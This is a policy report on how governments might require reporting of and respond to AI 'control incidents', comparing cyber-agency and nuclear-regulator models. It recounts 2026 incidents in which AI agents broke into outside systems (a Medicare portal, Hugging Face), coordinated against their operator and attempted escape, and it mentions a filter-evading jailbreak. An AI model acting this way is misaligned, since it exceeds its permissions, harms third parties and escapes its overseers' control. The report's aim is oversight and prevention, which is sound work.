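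The wording of the duty affects what companies report. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies then did not report breaches even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. Car manufacturers also exploited vague wording by telling the US road safety regulator that the problems it asked about were not safety-related. In one case, the manufacturer later recalled vehicles for those same problems.

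If the US agencies' definition of a control incident became a legal trigger for reporting, the word "significant" would leave companies similar room for argument. A narrower rule could depend on a fact that is harder to dispute, such as whether an agent entered someone else's computer system without permission. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach, however minor it thought the consequences were.

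Near misses are much more common than harmful events. In one hospital study, 82% of reported incidents hurt nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. By another estimate, there are up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. Near misses therefore offer many chances to learn. Wei and Heim found general agreement that people who report their own near misses should not be punished.

In AI, the number of reports could be overwhelming. If even one in a million of the runs OpenAI searched had contained an attempt to get round a restriction, the company would have had to file thousands of reports. Developers could instead send regular counts of routine cases, and report individually any attempt that used a new method or nearly succeeded.

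A government should also avoid depending on one kind of reporter. Airlines and airports are good at reporting collisions between aircraft and wildlife, and a study estimated that 91% of collisions reach the US aviation regulator. Even so, air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the regulator's database and added details to another 7%. Members of the public are less likely to contact a government. In a European survey, consumers with a faulty product told the shop or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% and a government agency 10%. Somebody who finds an AI agent in their system will probably complain to a hosting company or a developer first, so those companies need to know where to forward the complaint.

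A single point of contact can get reports to the right agency faster. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center takes reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, then forwards each to the agency that handles it. By contrast, 22 US federal agencies have at least 45 separate cyber reporting requirements, some of them duplicates. If Canberra had had a single AI incident line, OpenAI would not have had to choose which inbox to write to, and the person who answered would have known to call the National Cyber Security Coordinator.

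### Apollo Research's proposal

A company can meet a short deadline only if its staff can quickly tell whether an event is reportable. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that developers do most of this assessment before they release a model. The proposed scheme, from Apollo Research, would be compulsory in the United States and would cover only the most extreme threats.

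Before releasing a frontier model, the developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. It consists of specific claims, each backed by evidence. For example, the developer might claim that the model cannot help a technically capable person with no security training to find and exploit software flaws, and cite an experiment in which such people did no better with the model than without it. An incident is "any event which weakens a claim made in a national security case". If an attacker is found using the model to learn how to sabotage an electricity substation, the claim looks false and the developer must report the incident.

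Ortega contrasts this with a definition from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, which covers events that "could plausibly lead to" serious harms. An employee on night duty may not know whether an event could plausibly disable a water treatment plant. Checking the event against a list of written claims is easier, though Ortega accepts that some cases will still be difficult. The definition based on written claims also covers near misses, because an event can disprove a claim without hurting anyone.

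**Rapid response.** The developer notifies a government agency immediately, and at most 24 hours after discovering the incident. It can call an emergency phone line or send a standard form to an inbox monitored day and night. The first report need only summarise what happened, the effects and what the developer has done so far. The agency then coordinates containment if necessary. Other dangerous industries have similar deadlines. US laboratories have 24 hours to report the escape of a genetically engineered organism, and nuclear plants have between one and 24 hours to report an incident, depending on its severity.

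Once the danger has passed, the agency can investigate the cause, with a right to see documents and test results and to examine the model. To strengthen defences, it can then order changes to safety and security procedures at every relevant developer, including the one that had the incident.

Ortega illustrates the scheme with an invented attack in which somebody uses a model to write deceptive emails to electricity workers. The developer calls the agency six hours after finding out, and the agency warns the grid operator. Twenty days after the first report, the agency starts investigating the cause and finds a new trick for getting past the filter that screens users' requests. It orders developers to test future models against that trick before releasing them.

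### Incidents the developer misses or did not foresee

As written, Ortega's scheme would not have covered the Medicare breach or the Hugging Face break-in, because it applies only to models already on public release. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write cases for models they use internally, and after the events of 2026 that extension looks necessary.

If the scheme had included internal models, OpenAI would have had to report by 13 August instead of 10 September, four weeks earlier. But the 24-hour clock starts only when the developer discovers the incident, so the rule would not have shortened the 54 days before discovery. Ortega doesn't specify how developers should find incidents or how hard they should look.

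If the deadline for reporting an incident runs from its discovery, a company can benefit from not looking. A legislature could respond by requiring developers to monitor their agents, keep the logs for a fixed period and search them again whenever a new kind of incident comes to light. OpenAI and Anthropic both found old breaches this way in 2026, but they did so voluntarily. A response body also needs independent sources, such as victims, cloud providers and the developer's own staff. Ortega suggests the scheme may also need a way for consumers and for companies that build on the models to report incidents.

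The scheme can catch incidents that the developer did not foresee if they disprove a broader claim. In the electricity example, the developer had not thought of deceptive emails, but it had claimed that its safeguards were robust, and the attack disproved that. However, each extra claim creates more things to report, so a developer has an incentive to claim as little as possible. Ortega suggests that the agency review each case before release and insist on some broad claims, for example that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and that the list of threats is complete. Almost any serious unforeseen incident would weaken one of those claims.

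Broad claims bring back some of the vagueness the scheme was meant to remove. OpenAI could have argued that reading program files on a website of medical statistics did not show an unacceptable risk to national security, and Ortega sets no standard for how much an event must weaken a claim. A claim about containment would have worked better. If OpenAI had stated that agents in training could not enter outside systems without permission, the Medicare breach would have plainly contradicted it.

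### What the law requires now

The EU, California and New York have passed laws requiring developers of advanced models to report certain incidents. The EU's duty applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. California's duty comes from a 2025 law, SB 53, and New York's from the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and then amended. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Wiley, dates the final version to 27 March 2026.

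| | EU | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| To whom | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services |
| Trigger | A "serious incident": death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | A "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control that causes death or injury | A "critical safety incident", with a definition close to California's |
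| How soon | Without undue delay; the code of practice sets limits that include two days for critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to the public | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| In force | Yes | Yes | From 1 January 2027 |

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* lists California's deadlines. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, confirms that the 15-day deadline runs from discovery. New York's standard deadline is much shorter, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, although the March amendments otherwise brought the Act closer to California's law. The department can write more detailed rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's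 *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The triggers are a bigger limitation than the deadlines. Wikipedia's article on the *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists four for New York:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
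- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test, in a way that increases catastrophic risk

The Medicare breach probably meets none of these. Nobody died or was injured, and the agent was in internal training or evaluation. The Hugging Face break-in was more serious, but it also hurt nobody and began in a test. The EU code's category of a serious cybersecurity breach is the closest fit for either event, though a company could dispute whether the Medicare breach was serious. None of the four New York triggers covers an ordinary near miss, such as the failed escape at OpenAI in May.

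If the Medicare breach had qualified, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August in California and by about 15 August in New York. Both dates are earlier than 10 September, but the report would have gone to a state office in the United States. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, California may share reports with its legislature and governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. Foreign governments are not on that list, so the Australian government would have depended on someone in the US federal government to pass the news on.

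The California Legislature required the Office of Emergency Services to accept reports from members of the public as well as developers, and IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, describes the same arrangement in New York. This is useful because victims and employees can report something that the developer has missed or kept quiet about. The reports are also short. They give the date, a plain description of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. Both legislatures evidently expected some incidents to happen before release, but they set the threshold too high to cover the ones that occurred in 2026.

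Reuters reported on 10 November that Australia would also make companies report AI breaches, and would create a regulator (The Express Tribune, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, 2026). PM&C's review recommended only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with deadlines, but proposed that the duty cover misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended, as well as cyber incidents. That would be much broader than the American triggers. Legislation is due in 2027.

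### Punishing silence without discouraging disclosure

The government also plans "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). This is understandable, because an apology is a small burden for a company of OpenAI's size, and *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the company conceded it had bungled its response. But OpenAI also found the breach by searching its own records, and told a victim who might never have known. If every such discovery leads to a fine, the next company may search less thoroughly. Wei and Heim found that firms afraid of lawsuits sometimes keep fewer records, which would leave investigators worse off than before.

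Since 1975, American pilots, controllers and mechanics who make or see a mistake have been able to report it to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system because, unlike the Federal Aviation Administration, it does not regulate airlines. NASA removes details that would identify the reporter, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally cannot use the report to punish anyone. NASA then publicises the hazards it finds. It has received more than two million reports, including information that was not available from any other source.

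The system supplements compulsory reporting. Airlines must still report accidents, and the National Transportation Safety Board still investigates them. The confidential reports mostly cover events that no reporting requirement would capture, often because only the person involved knows about them.

Railways have had much less success with the same idea. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a confidential system for reporting close calls, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 US railway companies joined. Some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Protection from punishment was evidently not enough without companies' support. The aviation regulator had won its industry's support by involving companies early in the design of its system.

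Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be as co-operative as airlines. The companies compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details, and their staff have almost no unions, whereas unions help to run some of aviation's other voluntary schemes. A close relationship with the companies could also make officials too sympathetic to them. Anonymity would be harder to protect than in aviation, because there are many thousands of pilots but only a few companies that train frontier models. A description of an unusual incident might identify the company even with its name removed.

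Confidentiality makes more sense for employees than for their employers. An engineer who reports that a manager ignored an alarm could lose their job, and people fear reprisals even when a system is fully anonymous. Full anonymity also prevents investigators from asking the reporter further questions. A confidential channel, in which the recipient knows the engineer's name but does not pass it on, avoids this problem. In other industries, companies reporting under a legal duty rarely get anonymity, and a response body would struggle to coordinate containment with a company it could not identify.

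In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers could not obtain the reports for use in court. A government could offer AI companies similar protection for their first notification, while still letting victims use other evidence to sue over the incident. It could reserve its heaviest penalties for companies that report late, hide what they know or fail to search their records. Under this approach, Australia would have penalised OpenAI for taking four weeks to report the incident after discovering it, but not for searching its records.

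Reports of near misses need more protection, and probably a different recipient. An evaluator such as the UK's AISI is the closest equivalent to NASA, although its own tests can go wrong too. A regulator may be a poor choice even if companies trust it. Wei and Heim point out that regulators sometimes avoid asking for reports that could make them look bad, and the Australian documents show government staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. The recipient should be required to pass on any sign that an incident is still under way, because keeping it confidential would add a fourth delay.

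## How far does the model of a national cyber agency fit?

Many governments already have a national cyber agency that takes urgent calls about computer intrusions at any hour. Extending its job to unintended AI behaviour would be quicker and cheaper than founding a new body, and the UK is exploring something close to this. The model suits the victim of a break-in well, but it is much less suited to the developer that caused it.

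### What the NCSC and CISA do

The UK's NCSC and its American counterpart, CISA, mainly publish security advice, warn organisations about threats, help victims, and coordinate the other responders. When a company calls the NCSC about an attack, staff assess how serious it is and explain what to do first. Private security firms usually do the clean-up. In a serious case, the NCSC also sends its own specialists and brings in the police, the relevant regulator and ministers. It handled 429 incidents in the year to August 2025 and rated 204 of them nationally significant.

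| | NCSC | CISA |
|---|---|---|
| Founded | 2016 | 2018 |
| Place in government | Part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency | Part of the Department of Homeland Security |
| Main users | Government, companies and the public | Federal civilian agencies, states and operators of critical infrastructure |
| What it can compel | Almost nothing; separate regulators enforce security rules | Security fixes at federal civilian agencies, and a few kinds of disclosure by companies |

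CISA's powers over companies are narrow. For example, it can require an internet provider to identify the owner of vulnerable equipment in critical infrastructure so that CISA can warn the owner. A 2022 law also required it to write rules under which infrastructure operators must report serious incidents within 72 hours, and it can subpoena operators that fail to report. It generally cannot order a private company to fix a security problem.

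The NCSC is part of GCHQ, which intercepts foreign communications, so it can sometimes see an attack from the attacker's side. It may be able to warn a company that has noticed nothing, or recognise the habits of a known hacking group. But GCHQ's secrecy also applies to the NCSC. The Freedom of Information Act covers neither body, and analysts often cannot tell a victim how they know something. GCHQ employs only British citizens and vets them at length, which rules out many AI researchers. When its staff find a software flaw, they can tell the manufacturer, which will fix it, or keep it for spying. GCHQ's stated policy is to disclose by default, but outsiders cannot check individual decisions. CISA, which relies on other agencies for most of its secret intelligence, can publish more of its work.

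In a control incident, intelligence of this kind would be most useful at the start, when nobody knows whether there is a human attacker. If an intelligence agency had been able to rule out the usual foreign groups in July, investigators looking for whoever broke into Hugging Face might have turned to AI developers sooner. After that, the important evidence is in a developer's logs, which no one should need to intercept. Secrecy is then mostly harmful, because other developers and possible victims need to know what happened.

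Both agencies already give advice about AI agents. On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) announced guidance written with the NSA, the NCSC and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada and New Zealand. It recommends denying agents broad access to sensitive data or critical systems, and monitoring them continuously. According to *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026), the NCSC urged organisations in August to use sandboxes, human oversight and tight access controls. The May guidance was for organisations adopting agents, but the most serious escape began two months later inside a company that makes them.

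### WannaCry

The 2017 WannaCry attack shows what a cyber agency can do in an emergency and how much it depends on others. On 12 May, a program began locking files on computers around the world and demanding a ransom to release them. It copied itself through a flaw in Windows and reached more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. The US National Security Agency had reportedly known about the flaw for years and used it for spying, until somebody published the agency's hacking tools. Microsoft had released a fix in March.

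Nobody had aimed the attack at England's National Health Service (NHS), but it did a lot of damage there. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, found that it disrupted at least 81 of the 236 NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services, and infected 595 family doctors' practices. The NHS cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and patients in five areas had to travel further for emergency care. The health department later put the cost at £92 million.

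The NCSC, then seven months old, published instructions over the weekend and worked with the National Crime Agency and the NHS. Chatham House, a London think tank, highlights the direct contacts between technical experts in different countries, which could operate outside normal diplomacy. But the spread stopped because a security researcher, Marcus Hutchins, noticed that the program tried to contact an unregistered web address, and he registered it. New copies then reached the address and shut down, though this did not unlock machines that were already locked.

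The auditors' lessons were mostly about preparation. NHS Digital, which ran national IT services, had told trusts in March and April to install Microsoft's fix. It had inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack. None passed, but NHS Digital could not order them to improve. The health department had a response plan but had never tested it locally, so it was unclear at first who should lead. Trusts reported the attack to several different bodies, including the police. Some had lost their email, and staff kept in touch through WhatsApp on their own phones. The auditors wanted a plan with clear roles, checks that trusts acted on warnings, and communications that would keep working during an attack.

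Good advice had therefore been available for two months, but organisations were free to ignore it. The NCSC recommendations that, according to Narayan, would have prevented the AI incidents of summer 2026 were also available but optional, and some of the world's best-funded technology companies had not fully implemented them. More advice from the same source is unlikely to be enough.

### The case for adding AI to the job

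The incidents so far have mostly looked like work for a cyber agency. At Hugging Face and Services Australia, agents got into computer systems without permission, and so did Claude in the four cases Anthropic examined. Somebody had to find out what the agents had reached, close the way in, replace credentials and warn other possible victims, all of which cyber agencies do routinely.

National cyber agencies also have staff on duty at night. A new AI body would need at least five or six people to staff one desk around the clock, not counting anyone it sent out to help, and those people might have nothing to do for much of the year. A cyber agency can spread the cost across its other work.

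Building contacts takes longer than hiring staff. Cyber agencies already know whom to call at cloud providers, power companies and hospitals, and they know one another. The six agencies that issued the May guidance come from five countries, including the United States, where most of the leading AI developers are based. When Australia learned of the Medicare breach, its cyber officials already had American colleagues they could call.

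Existing plans would save time too. The UK sorts cyber incidents into six categories, from a local incident affecting an individual or small business to a national emergency, and the category determines who leads. The police handle the least serious cases. In a national emergency, ministers lead through the government's crisis committee and the NCSC coordinates the technical work. The UK could use the same categories for AI incidents, but officials would have to rewrite the descriptions. These depend heavily on disruption to essential services, so they could understate an incident in which an agent had copied itself to hundreds of rented machines but had not yet disrupted anything.

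Cyber agencies have dealt with accidents as well as attacks. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and shutting down doctors' appointment systems. There was no attacker, and the company that caused the problem held most of the evidence. The NCSC and CISA still passed on instructions, coordinated with CrowdStrike and warned that criminals were exploiting the confusion. This is the best precedent for arguing that the model can extend to unintended AI behaviour. However, CrowdStrike's customers noticed the problem at once, and the company withdrew the update in little over an hour and had strong commercial reasons to help. A developer whose agents have entered someone else's server unnoticed might face none of these pressures.

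### The 2023 rapid response proposal

NAIAC, a committee of outside experts that advised the American president on AI, suggested borrowing from cybersecurity well before the first serious incident. Its *Creating Institutional Structures to Support Safer AI Systems* (2023) proposed an AI Lead Rapid Response Team (ALRT) to keep a list of AI incidents and vulnerabilities, test models, plan for AI threats and coordinate the response to them. The team would cover commercial, government and military systems and handle both public and classified work.

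NAIAC modelled the team on the first Computer Emergency Response Team, the forerunner of today's cyber agencies. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, set it up in 1988 in response to the Morris worm, a program that a graduate student had released onto the early internet and that spread far more aggressively than he intended. DARPA placed this first team in an existing research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, and it had its basic capabilities within months. CISA now supports the same function.

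NAIAC wanted to repeat this. The Department of Commerce would lead, and departments such as Defense or Energy would help. The team would work from a federally funded research centre, which an outside organisation runs under a long-term government contract. Such a centre can start quickly and handle companies' trade secrets.

The events of 2026 make two parts of the design look weak. The team was to avoid duplicating cyber agencies by covering only risks "unique to AI", but the Hugging Face break-in involved both a familiar problem, stolen credentials, and a new one, 1,200 agents exchanging messages against their operator's wishes. ALRT and CISA would each have handled only part of the incident. NAIAC's proposal also gave the team no power to obtain evidence, and relied on companies to share information in a trusted environment. It combined emergency work with long-term jobs such as developing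 training courses and setting research priorities, so ALRT would have been closer to a research and advice centre with a response team attached than to an emergency service. The month after the proposal, the Commerce Department announced an AI testing institute, the forerunner of CAISI, but the institute's main job was evaluation.

### When the caller is also the cause

A cyber agency normally helps a victim against an outside attacker. The victim wants the attacker out and gains by sharing what it knows. The Medicare breach did not fit this pattern.

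| | WannaCry | Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the problem | Hackers whom the UK and US governments linked to North Korea | An agent that OpenAI was running |
| Who knew first | The victims, whose screens displayed a ransom demand | OpenAI, which waited four weeks to tell the victim |
| Main evidence | Infected machines, whose owners wanted help | OpenAI's logs |
| How to close the way in | Install Microsoft's fix | Repair the faulty web portal |
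| How to stop a repeat | Install future fixes promptly and replace old systems | Also change how OpenAI trains, confines and monitors its agents |

Cyber agencies get information from victims partly by promising discretion. In 2023, for example, the NCSC agreed with the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, that it would not pass on what an organisation had told it in confidence without that organisation's consent. This makes sense for a hospital that fears a fine for losing patients' records, but less sense for a developer whose AI agents broke into the hospital. The hospital may never learn why the break-in happened if the agency keeps the developer's report confidential, but if the agency passes everything to a regulator, other developers will be warier of reporting incidents.

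An agency could deal with this by keeping its usual promise to the victim, and telling the developer from the start that it will share technical facts with anyone at risk and preserve evidence for an investigation. Someone would first have to decide whether the caller is the victim or the developer. This was easy in the end with Hugging Face and OpenAI, but a company that has customised another firm's model and deployed it on a customer's network might be the victim, the cause or both.

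The agency also has no good way to test what the developer tells it. A cyber analyst can examine an infected hospital computer directly, but investigators may need a model's training history, earlier versions and transcripts of thousands of similar runs to establish why it did something. Chatham House suggests making national AI safety institutes the technical authorities in a crisis, because they have research links and agreements with developers that other public bodies lack. In the UK, the NCSC could run the response while AISI staff questioned the developer's engineers. But AISI also depends on developers giving it access voluntarily, so it may be reluctant to ask hostile questions.

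### Harms without a breach, and faults without a patch

Some control incidents don't involve a breach of any computer system. A purchasing agent might use its valid login to order ten thousand times as much of a chemical as needed. Trading agents at several banks might react to one another and make a price collapse, even though every order was authorised.

In these cases the right experts would be at the financial regulator or the chemical supplier. A cyber agency could still usefully take the call and find them, but its own specialists would have little to add.

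The second difficulty is that a model's behaviour is harder to repair than a security flaw. Software manufacturers fix most security flaws by changing a few lines of code, and the agency then has to get everybody to install the new version. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can point to a line of code that made an agent break into a website. The developer can train the model further, filter its actions, restrict its tools or withdraw it. But further training may suppress the behaviour only in the situations the developer thought to test, and the developer cannot recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

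After the Medicare breach, Services Australia could repair its portal, but every other website with an unknown flaw remained exposed to the next agent that tried to get its data.

In UKTN's *NCSC concerned over 'unsanctioned actions' of frontier AI models*, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, calls for strong safeguards and real-time oversight from the outset, because detection after an incident "will not be enough". AISI warned in the same week that harm may come from capable agents inside a developer's research environment, as well as from people misusing public models. The NCSC can advise a developer on how to run that environment but cannot inspect it unless invited.

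### The Australian argument for a separate plan

The Australian government's crisis framework lists hazards, each with a lead minister, a coordinating department and a plan. AI was not on the list when Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of Good Ancestors, an Australian charity, published *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* in Open Forum, before the Medicare breach became public. The government intended to handle AI incidents within the existing framework, and Grundy and Sadler expected officials to fall back on the nearest entry, cyber. The cybersecurity minister would then lead, the Department of Home Affairs would coordinate, and officials would use the cyber response plan.

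They gave two examples in which this would go wrong. In one, an AI system coaches users through making a biological weapon. In the other, a model escapes its operator's control and copies itself. Neither necessarily involves a breach of anyone's computer security. Officials would invite the wrong people, who would struggle to understand the problem and would have "the wrong playbook". The response should include health authorities and the model's developer in the first example, and companies that rent out computing power in the second.

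Grundy and Sadler wanted AI to become a named hazard with its own plan. The plan would list possible measures, such as restricting access to a model, changing its settings, returning to an earlier version or isolating the systems it runs on. It would also set out who can authorise each measure and what else would stop working as a result. Before any incident, officials would meet developers and data centre operators, practise with them, and agree lines of communication with the United States. Grundy and Sadler also wanted the government to review its critical infrastructure law, which did not treat the computing behind advanced AI as a distinct source of risk.

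The Medicare breach supports part of this, because officials were slow to recognise what they were dealing with. But it was an intrusion into a government computer, which fits the usual definition of a cyber incident, and a separate AI plan might not have helped staff who thought they were reading an ordinary bug report. They needed an instruction to telephone somebody whenever an AI developer reports that its own system has broken into a government computer.

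The objection to a separate agency, as opposed to a separate plan, is that it would compete with the cyber agency for the same scarce people and leave callers unsure whom to ring. If the UK or Australia had separate numbers for hackers and AI, a company in Hugging Face's position would have to work out which was responsible before it could report the incident. During WannaCry, leaving victims to choose whom to contact caused confusion, even though there was only one kind of emergency. NAIAC's instruction not to duplicate existing cyber work reflected a similar concern.

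That objection is much weaker against what Grundy and Sadler proposed. A government could keep one contact number and one duty team, and give the team an AI plan, a list of AI specialists and a rule for when to call them. The duty officer would first ask the questions common to every case, such as what is happening and how to stop it spreading, and would hand over the lead if the incident turned out to be a biological threat or a market collapse. The arrangement would still fail if cyber officials held on to cases they did not understand, so the plan would need a time limit for deciding who leads.

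### The British test

The UK is trying to fit AI into its cyber arrangements. On 12 October 2026, Narayan told Parliament that the government was working with the NCSC, AISI and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport to plan its response to serious harm by AI agents (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). The Cabinet Office acknowledged in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that a major incident involving agents could move faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments are set up to handle, and that responding would take new expertise. The announcement did not put any of the three organisations in charge.

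Narayan also said the government was considering how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before Parliament, could cover AI. Ministers wanted ways to identify and report near misses, reduce AI risks that run across several organisations, and learn from incidents. The risks they were considering included loss of control. In a speech the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) recalled that early laws against child labour achieved little until Parliament created a factory inspectorate in 1833, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. This history is a good argument for giving somebody both expertise and authority, but the NCSC has much more expertise than authority.

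The Bill expands the rules on the security of essential services such as energy, health and drinking water. It adds large data centres, companies that manage other organisations' IT, and firms that control large amounts of electricity used by smart appliances, according to a July House of Lords debate published by Westminster Brief. An organisation would have to notify its regulator within 24 hours of learning of a qualifying incident and send a fuller report within 72 hours. The NCSC would also receive the notifications, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The duty also covers significant security incidents that have not yet interrupted a service.

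*The bill reshaping the cyber security landscape (UK)* (2026), by the law firm Kennedys, puts the maximum penalty for breaching these duties at £17 million or 4% of global turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower tier of £10 million or 2%. Ministers could also direct organisations to act when an incident might affect national security. The Bill leaves the NCSC as an adviser and gives the powers to regulators and ministers. That division lets the NCSC remain a body that companies are willing to call, though they will know that a regulator also sees their notification.

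On 19 October the UK government tabled an amendment on AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the amendment is meant to help understand how AI cyber security incidents occur and prevent repeats. The details will follow in secondary legislation after consultation with industry. Another change would limit sharing information abroad to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the other Five Eyes intelligence allies (the US, Australia, Canada and New Zealand). This covers the home governments of most leading developers but excludes China, where the best open-weight models come from.

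In an opinion piece for UnHerd, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) objects that the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and order them to run tests themselves, with sanctions for refusal. If a power company uses a model, the model's developer could fall under the Bill as a critical supplier. Smith complains that the government introduced these powers at the last substantive stage for amendments, and worries that foreign companies will release their models late in Britain or not at all. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the US, companies had delayed or withheld 7% of releases in the UK and 11% in the EU.

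The complaint about scrutiny is fair, since peers had about a week to consider such a far-reaching clause. The release figures are weaker evidence, because they cover a period before the clause existed and so cannot show what it would do. Even the EU, with its much more extensive AI law, was only four percentage points worse. Others in Parliament wanted a more direct approach. The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones tabled amendments that referred to a new Office for Cyber Resilience and to inspection and enforcement powers for AISI. That would give authority to people who understand the models, at some risk to the voluntary access their work has depended on.

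Suppose an agent in an American laboratory broke into an NHS computer the way OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal. Under the Bill's ordinary rules, the NHS organisation would have to report a qualifying incident within 24 hours of noticing it, but Services Australia apparently never noticed its break-in. The developer knew, but it would have to report only if the government had designated it as a critical supplier or written such a duty into the later regulations. Near misses inside the laboratory raise the same question of whether the developer would have to report. If the regulations are also limited to "cyber security" incidents, they might not cover an agent that misuses its own valid login.

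The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and Business Quarter reports that the Bill returns to the Lords on 7 December. If the Bill passes with the AI clause intact, ministers will still have to consult industry and write the regulations before developers have to report under them.

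## How far does the model of a nuclear regulator fit?

A cyber agency usually learns about a developer's systems only after something has gone wrong, and it cannot inspect them uninvited. A nuclear regulator studies a plant before it opens, can enter it at any time and can shut it down. This kind of regulator would suit the laboratories where the incidents of 2026 began, but it would be much less suited to AI models that have left the laboratory. Nuclear regulators also handle only part of the response to an emergency.

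### From licence to shutdown order

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) both base their regulation on licences. The NRC's *Governing Legislation* explains that US law requires a licence for civilian nuclear facilities and lets the NRC set and enforce safety standards by rule or order. British operators need a licence before they install or run a reactor, and the ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017) lists the 36 standard conditions attached to it.

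The operator also has to write a safety case, a documented argument that the plant is safe, and add to it at each stage of the plant's life. According to ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), a company can get its licence once it has shown that the site is suitable and that it has the staff and procedures to manage safety there. Before it lays the first safety-related concrete, it needs a further report justifying construction. The licence conditions extend the case to operation and decommissioning and require regular reviews. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* explains that the case must also identify the limits within which the plant has to run.

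Another condition requires each British operator to have a nuclear safety committee of at least seven people, including someone independent of its operations. The operator sends ONR a record of every meeting within 14 days. If it intends to reject the committee's advice, it has to tell ONR and give its reasons.

Inspectors then check whether the operator does what it promised. In the United States, at least two NRC inspectors live near each plant and work only there.

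When something goes wrong at a reactor, the operator must call the NRC within a few hours, under deadlines set in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*.

| Deadline | Examples of what an American plant must report |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | Declaring an emergency; deliberately departing from the operating limits to protect the public |
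| 4 hours | Starting a shutdown that the operating limits require; an unplanned emergency shutdown of a running reactor; a safety event that the operator plans to announce or has reported to another government agency |
| 8 hours | Serious deterioration of a main safety barrier; a condition nobody has analysed that makes the plant significantly less safe; a fault that could have stopped an essential safety system from working |

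Most of these triggers describe the state of the plant, so the operator doesn't have to decide whether anyone might have been hurt. In Ortega's example, a Connecticut plant notified the NRC in 2024 because a backup containment structure had been out of action for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown. The operator must also report events it discovers up to three years after they happened. After the first call, it must immediately report any plant behaviour it does not understand, and keep a line open if the NRC asks.

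Both regulators can order a shutdown. In March 1987 the NRC closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. There had been no accident, but the reactors stayed off for about two years.

### Who does what in an emergency

In countries with nuclear power, the operator cools the reactor during an accident and the civil protection authorities evacuate nearby towns. The regulator does neither job, but works between the two.

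| | In a nuclear accident | In an AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Shuts down and cools the reactor; estimates how bad the accident is | The developer stops its agents and traces what they did |
| Regulator | Checks the operator's assessment, advises the authorities and orders action if necessary | Most countries have nobody with this job |
| Civil protection | Warns, shelters or evacuates people nearby | A cyber agency warns possible victims; cloud providers isolate machines |

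In an emergency, an American plant must call state or local agencies first and the NRC immediately after, because the local agencies may need to evacuate people. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the operator's emergency plan is part of the safety analysis it submits for its licence. British operators must consult local authorities and anyone else whose help they would need, and rehearse their emergency plans as often as ONR specifies.

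This planning relies on geography. Plans to protect people from a radioactive plume at an American nuclear plant cover the area within about ten miles, so officials know in advance which schools and hospitals to call. An AI agent with internet access has no such zone. OpenAI's agents reached a model-hosting company and an Australian health portal within a few weeks of each other, and nobody could have identified those two in advance. An AI emergency plan would have to name the organisations that can help, such as cloud providers and foreign cyber agencies, and set out how to find the victims during the incident.

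### The Atomic Energy Commission

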